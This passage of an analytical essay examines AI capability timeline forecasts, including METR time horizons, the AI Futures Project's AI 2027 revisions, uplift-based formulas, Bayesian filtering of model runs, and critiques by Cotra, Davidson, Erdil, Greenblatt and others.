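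The table applies each approach to the 80 percent time horizon, which was 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. In the feedback model, research starts at the same pace, and each doubling speeds it up by a tenth of its original speed. A working year is 2,000 hours.

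| | Reaches one working year | Reaches three working years |
|---|---|---|
| Old slope (doubling every 7 months) | September 2032 | August 2033 |
| Recent slope (doubling every 4 months) | September 2029 | March 2030 |
| Superexponential curve | January 2028 | February 2028 |
| Feedback model | May 2028 | August 2028 |

On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, and tripling the target delays the forecast by less than two months. Growth also speeds up in this feedback model, but doubling times shrink too slowly for the horizon ever to become infinite.

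### *AI 2027* and its critics

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has used all three approaches and explains its revisions publicly. In its 2025 scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, and other authors had later medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

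The dates relied partly on a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best engineers at an AI company faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that a few unsupported assumptions largely determined its results, despite the scenario's five research appendices and simulation code. In 40 to 45 percent of the model's runs, the time horizon followed a superexponential curve that reached infinity within 25 to 90 months. Those runs largely determined the median, so AI's measured ability at the start hardly affected it. In the example above, halving GPT-5's horizon would delay the superexponential forecast by about one month, compared with four months for a forecast that extends the recent slope.

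Eli Lifland, who led the work on the model, accepted some of the corrections, but the group kept the superexponential curve as an option. Kokotajlo defended it when readers of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned it again. He argued that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must reach infinity at some date. In his toy model, an AI starts a task ahead of a person, but the person gains more from each extra hour and eventually overtakes it. The horizon is the time this takes. As AI systems get better at using extra hours, the person takes longer to overtake them, until the person can no longer do so at any task length.

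A reader, also a physicist, replied that a ten-year horizon would already exceed what an engineer does in a career, so ordinary exponential growth could carry AI past human ability without the horizon ever becoming infinite. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a reasonable view, and users of the group's later model can choose it. His own argument shows at most that the curve must steepen eventually, but a forecast for the next two years needs evidence that it is steepening now.

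The model's median forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he was forecasting a harder milestone for 2027.

### One later forecast, then two earlier ones

In December 2025 the group replaced the old model. The new one forecasts when the *Automated Coder* (AC) will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than the old model's, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo felt the new dates were too late but trusted the model over his intuition.

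| Medians for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| After the December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision came mostly from extrapolating a faster trend. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's new task set and the latest models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80 percent horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut was a judgment about what the milestone requires, which no measurement of the trend can settle. With a constant four-month doubling time, it alone brings the date forward by six months.

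Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to fix this weakness. They admitted that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and they added two other ways to date it, company revenue and coding "uplift". Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If today's uplift is $u_0$, the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $U$, then the wait is

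$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20, which means reaching the target in 21 months, in May 2028. The full model gives earlier dates because it includes the effect of AI progress speeding up AI research.

The doubling time was the least certain of these inputs. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 had doubled about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's trend line, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again, partly to defer to colleagues who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the simple formula gives November 2027.

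Methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same person chose the inputs for each method, and all three use the same model of computing power and research. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results.

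Each author then adjusted the model's output. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier, while Lifland moved his later because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. They also specified that their forecasts now assumed developers would go as fast as the technology allows, which earlier forecasts had left unclear.

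The group also compared events with the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and by August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65 percent relied mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was at only 17 percent of its predicted level. The scenario's defenders replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction. The low uplift figure was still an important warning, because the scenario's takeoff depends on that speedup.

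### The November surprise

By November that shortfall had apparently turned into a lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, and its guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. The part due to AI is then

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model, run with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. To see when the scenario itself reached that point, the team reproduced its path in a model and got about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Reality was therefore five months ahead.

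The figure of 1.7 depends on METR's estimates, which are uncertain. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, as before, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace gives 1.2 to 2.6, and its estimate of 1.4 for all developers together gives 1.3. If AI caused only 40 percent of Anthropic's increase, the figure falls from 1.7 to about 1.4.

Lifland and colleagues now focused on the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. SAR is harder to reach than an Automated Coder because the AI must also choose research directions and interpret results. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

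They kept their model but used only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. They also ran several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 |
| AI's research judgment, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
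| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Two of the methods each give two dates because their inputs are uncertain. For example, the speed-up per ECI point gives December if staff reports are accurate, and July if AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago. The paper also cites a model by Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, which puts superintelligence about a year away if AI research can keep speeding itself up without more computing power.

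The straight-line extension of research judgment matters most here because it gives 2027 without assuming any further speed-up. A steeper slope is therefore enough to produce most of the revision, without an intelligence explosion (progress that keeps accelerating as AI improves itself). But these methods are not independent, since several rely on Anthropic's models or reports from its staff.

### When to filter a model and when to replace it

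Keeping only the runs that match new data is a valid use of Bayes' rule, because the model is a large collection of possible settings and the data rule some of them out. This method works well when the event was unlikely for a reason the model already represents, such as an input that might have been higher than expected.

Fewer than 4 percent of runs had a speed-up at or above the observed one, so the new forecast depends on extreme combinations of settings that nobody had much reason to check. Filtering on 1.7 also treats a rough estimate as a known fact. For example, if the model's median speed-up were 1.25, with a 4 percent chance of more than 1.7, and the new estimate of 1.7 had a typical error of 25 percent, combining the two on a logarithmic scale would give about 1.4. A forecaster who starts from 1.7 instead is disregarding the model's estimate of the current speed-up while still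 relying on the model to predict what happens next.

A surprise should also lower confidence in the model itself. Suppose a forecaster was 80 percent sure of the model, and some alternative would have given this speed-up a 30 percent chance. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.35,$$

so confidence in the model drops from 80 to 35 percent. A good reason to start replacing a model is that the remaining runs get other things wrong, or that the likeliest cause of the surprise is missing from the model.

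In the median remaining run of Lifland and colleagues' model, AI's research judgment already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is at least plausible, because preliminary tests by P-Zero Research had put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. A second check went less well. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because the typical remaining run had been accelerating even faster. The group looked for errors in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusions.

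February 2027 is therefore the least reliable date in the table, and the forecasters did not adopt it as their forecast. Publishing the simpler methods beside it was sensible, since they had no time to build a new model and nobody could have tested one yet. Any new model would fit the surprise because its makers already knew about it, so the next measurement will be a better test. The rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November means the excess over 1 doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, AI would be speeding up progress about 2.3-fold by February 2027.

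Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also asked why forecasters had needed a METR report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. The criticism is partly fair, because all three of the group's updates in 2026 moved toward earlier dates, as would be expected if it were reacting too slowly. But AI companies have a commercial interest in making such statements, and outsiders had no independent estimate of AI's share before November.

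### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Computing power has kept growing at its old pace, so algorithms must account for the whole increase in the pace of progress. If they supplied a share $f$ of the earlier growth, they must now improve $1 + 1/f$ times as fast for the overall pace to double. That is three times as fast if the share was half, and 2.5 times if it was two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between two and three because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

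She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally for finding better algorithms. In the standard economic formula for this case, progress grows with the square root of labour if computing power stays the same. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Her last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. She guesses that after several months of fast progress, the necessary speed-up is about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Having ten times as many researchers would help less, because they would get in each other's way.

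The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour, and also on the starting point. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to increase about 6-fold if its weight is 0.5, 21-fold if it is 0.3, and less than 4-fold if it is 0.7. If the starting point is 1.7 instead of 2, labour has to increase only 4- to 6-fold, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. If the starting point is about 1.3, as METR's estimate for all developers implies, labour has to increase 2- to 3-fold.

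Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up is close to the twelvefold one some Anthropic staff report. This is weak support, because METR gave those reports little weight, and in August Kokotajlo had put the speed-up for coding at only twofold. Conversely, someone who doesn't believe that Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast has a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the doubling.

Cotra goes on to argue that faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, and that a naive extrapolation of this leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence for that last step is weaker than the evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He separates three links in the loop:

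- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
- **More labour makes research more effective.** If a shortage of computing power for experiments were already decisive, progress could not have doubled through labour. But a shortage could still come later. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, as Lorica reports.
- **More effective research produces better AI.** He revised this link up only a little.

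Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's role should raise their estimate of the third link, since something else must then have made research more productive. That doesn't follow if the cause was a one-off gain, such as Anthropic catching up on reasoning training. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation of AI research to make it two to three times faster.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

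All these forecasts extend abilities that AI already has to some degree. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts this method for such tasks but argues that it fails for tasks AI can't yet do. Two earlier assessments described the AI of their day well but were poor guides to 2025. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could only do work for which a programmer could write explicit rules. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

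Erdil proposes starting from the human brain instead. The brain performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so $10^{24}$ operations are enough to train a human-level mind with the right algorithm. Developers already use more than that but lack the algorithm. Evolution found one with at most $10^{45}$ operations. If AI research has used up to $10^{30}$ so far, 15 factors of ten remain. Erdil expected cumulative computing power to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of them and gives a 3 in 15, or 20 percent, chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this because the model may be wrong, but he thinks the resulting 10 percent is too low, since developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

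This method is useful for judging whether an early date is possible at all, but its estimate barely responds to a change of pace. If progress on benchmarks doubled, the estimate would hardly change unless the doubling came from more computing power. His warning does apply to the November forecasts, but nobody can yet tell in which direction. Those forecasts rest on the assumption that AI's judgment on research tasks with checkable answers will carry over to research whose results take months to evaluate.

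Ryan Greenblatt also distrusted an early date, but for a different reason. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI", roughly an AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines what progress would have to look like before then for the prediction to be likely, and concludes that it will probably fail. Greenblatt gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had also predicted intermediate steps, which outsiders could have checked sooner.

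In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt later reported a large error of his own. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and he raised his forecast of progress in 2026. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, however, the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's. The horizons on these two kinds of work therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or more than five doublings. An AI could complete enormous checkable projects and still be far from "powerful AI", so the error does not refute the low probability he gave it for early 2027.

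### Comparing dates for different milestones

Forecasters who give very different dates may be forecasting different things. Suppose that in April 2026 a panel had forecast when AI would outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that its median, assuming this happens by 2100, was 2050.

Comparing the imagined panel's 2050 directly with the AI Futures Project's 2027 would greatly exaggerate their disagreement. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to excel in one field, and might still do worse than a good lawyer or accountant at their jobs. The panel also answers before METR's report, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The panel's median, however, would be later if it allowed for the possibility that the milestone takes longer than this century.

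The project's closest equivalent is *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work. In November the project's forecasters gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's April median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030, and that winter he had expected superintelligence about two years after that milestone. So he expected AI to pass the broader milestone by about 2032. That would be about 18 years earlier than a median of 2050 also given in April, a gap too large for the wording of the questions to explain.

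Recent results favour the faster forecasts, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Experts and Todd himself also underestimated it, though experts did so by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and reading their six-month predictions as 6 to 18 months would have worked well. By that rule, an Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI" is a few months away could mean late 2027 as easily as early 2027, but no milestone in the 18 months Todd studied was anywhere near as broad.
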